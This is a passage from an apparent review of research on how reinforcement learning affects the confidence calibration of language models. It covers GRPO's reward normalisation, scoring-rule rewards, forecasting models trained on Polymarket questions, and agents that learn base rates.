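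Prompt wording explains little of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model that they trained to judge the answers had an error of 0.07 on similar questions and 0.24 on the others. A separate model can therefore recover much of the calibration lost in retraining.

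Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show how a single figure can hide growing overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness only and measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its own answer. Over five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But a second measure, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (By the paper's formula, this measure can't exceed the total calibration error, so the published figures must use a different denominator.)

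Ma and colleagues also found that the combined reward reduced accuracy. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model got 32.8% right, compared with 40.0% under the ordinary reward. They argue that when a model is overconfident, training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. Their own method, which applies separate rewards to the answer and the stated confidence, reached an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128 over the five benchmarks. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy with the combined reward, so the loss may depend on the task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another limit of this kind of training. It learns only from confidence values that the model already produces, so a model that never outputs 30% can't be rewarded for doing so.

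A proper scoring rule isn't enough to keep a model calibrated if the training algorithm distorts the scores. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 80% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast is better by 0.36. The 80% forecast therefore scores better on average, given the odds of each outcome. But after the division, the better forecast gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 in either case. The 100% forecast is better four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

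Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, measured the effect of this division. On synthetic data, GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. On data from gene-editing experiments, the errors were 0.292 and 0.036. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) studies the case closest to the forecasting program. A model with 14 billion parameters was trained on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with Brier scores as rewards, and tested on 1,265 later questions. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards was removed, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges.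 After training on a further 100,000 synthetic questions, the version without the division had improved on the model before reinforcement learning, with calibration error falling from 0.089 to 0.054 and Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192. The market's prices did better on both measures, at 0.043 and 0.151. Several of the researchers work for the company that generated the synthetic questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

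*FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent that trained on newly resolved questions for eight days in a row, during which its calibration error on a fixed set of 500 questions gradually fell. Frequent changes therefore need not harm a forecaster's calibration if each one responds to real outcomes under a suitable reward. But Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewards based only on outcomes may teach a model to state the base rate, the overall frequency of success.

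*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained to state its confidence at each step of household tasks in a text simulation. Training lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the version, which was closer to the 5.7% of steps that succeeded. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to learning that base rate. In the early steps, where 20.1% succeeded, training lowered the Brier score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. Predicting a 20.1% chance of success at each of these steps would have scored 0.161, so most of the improvement required no ability to tell which steps would fail.
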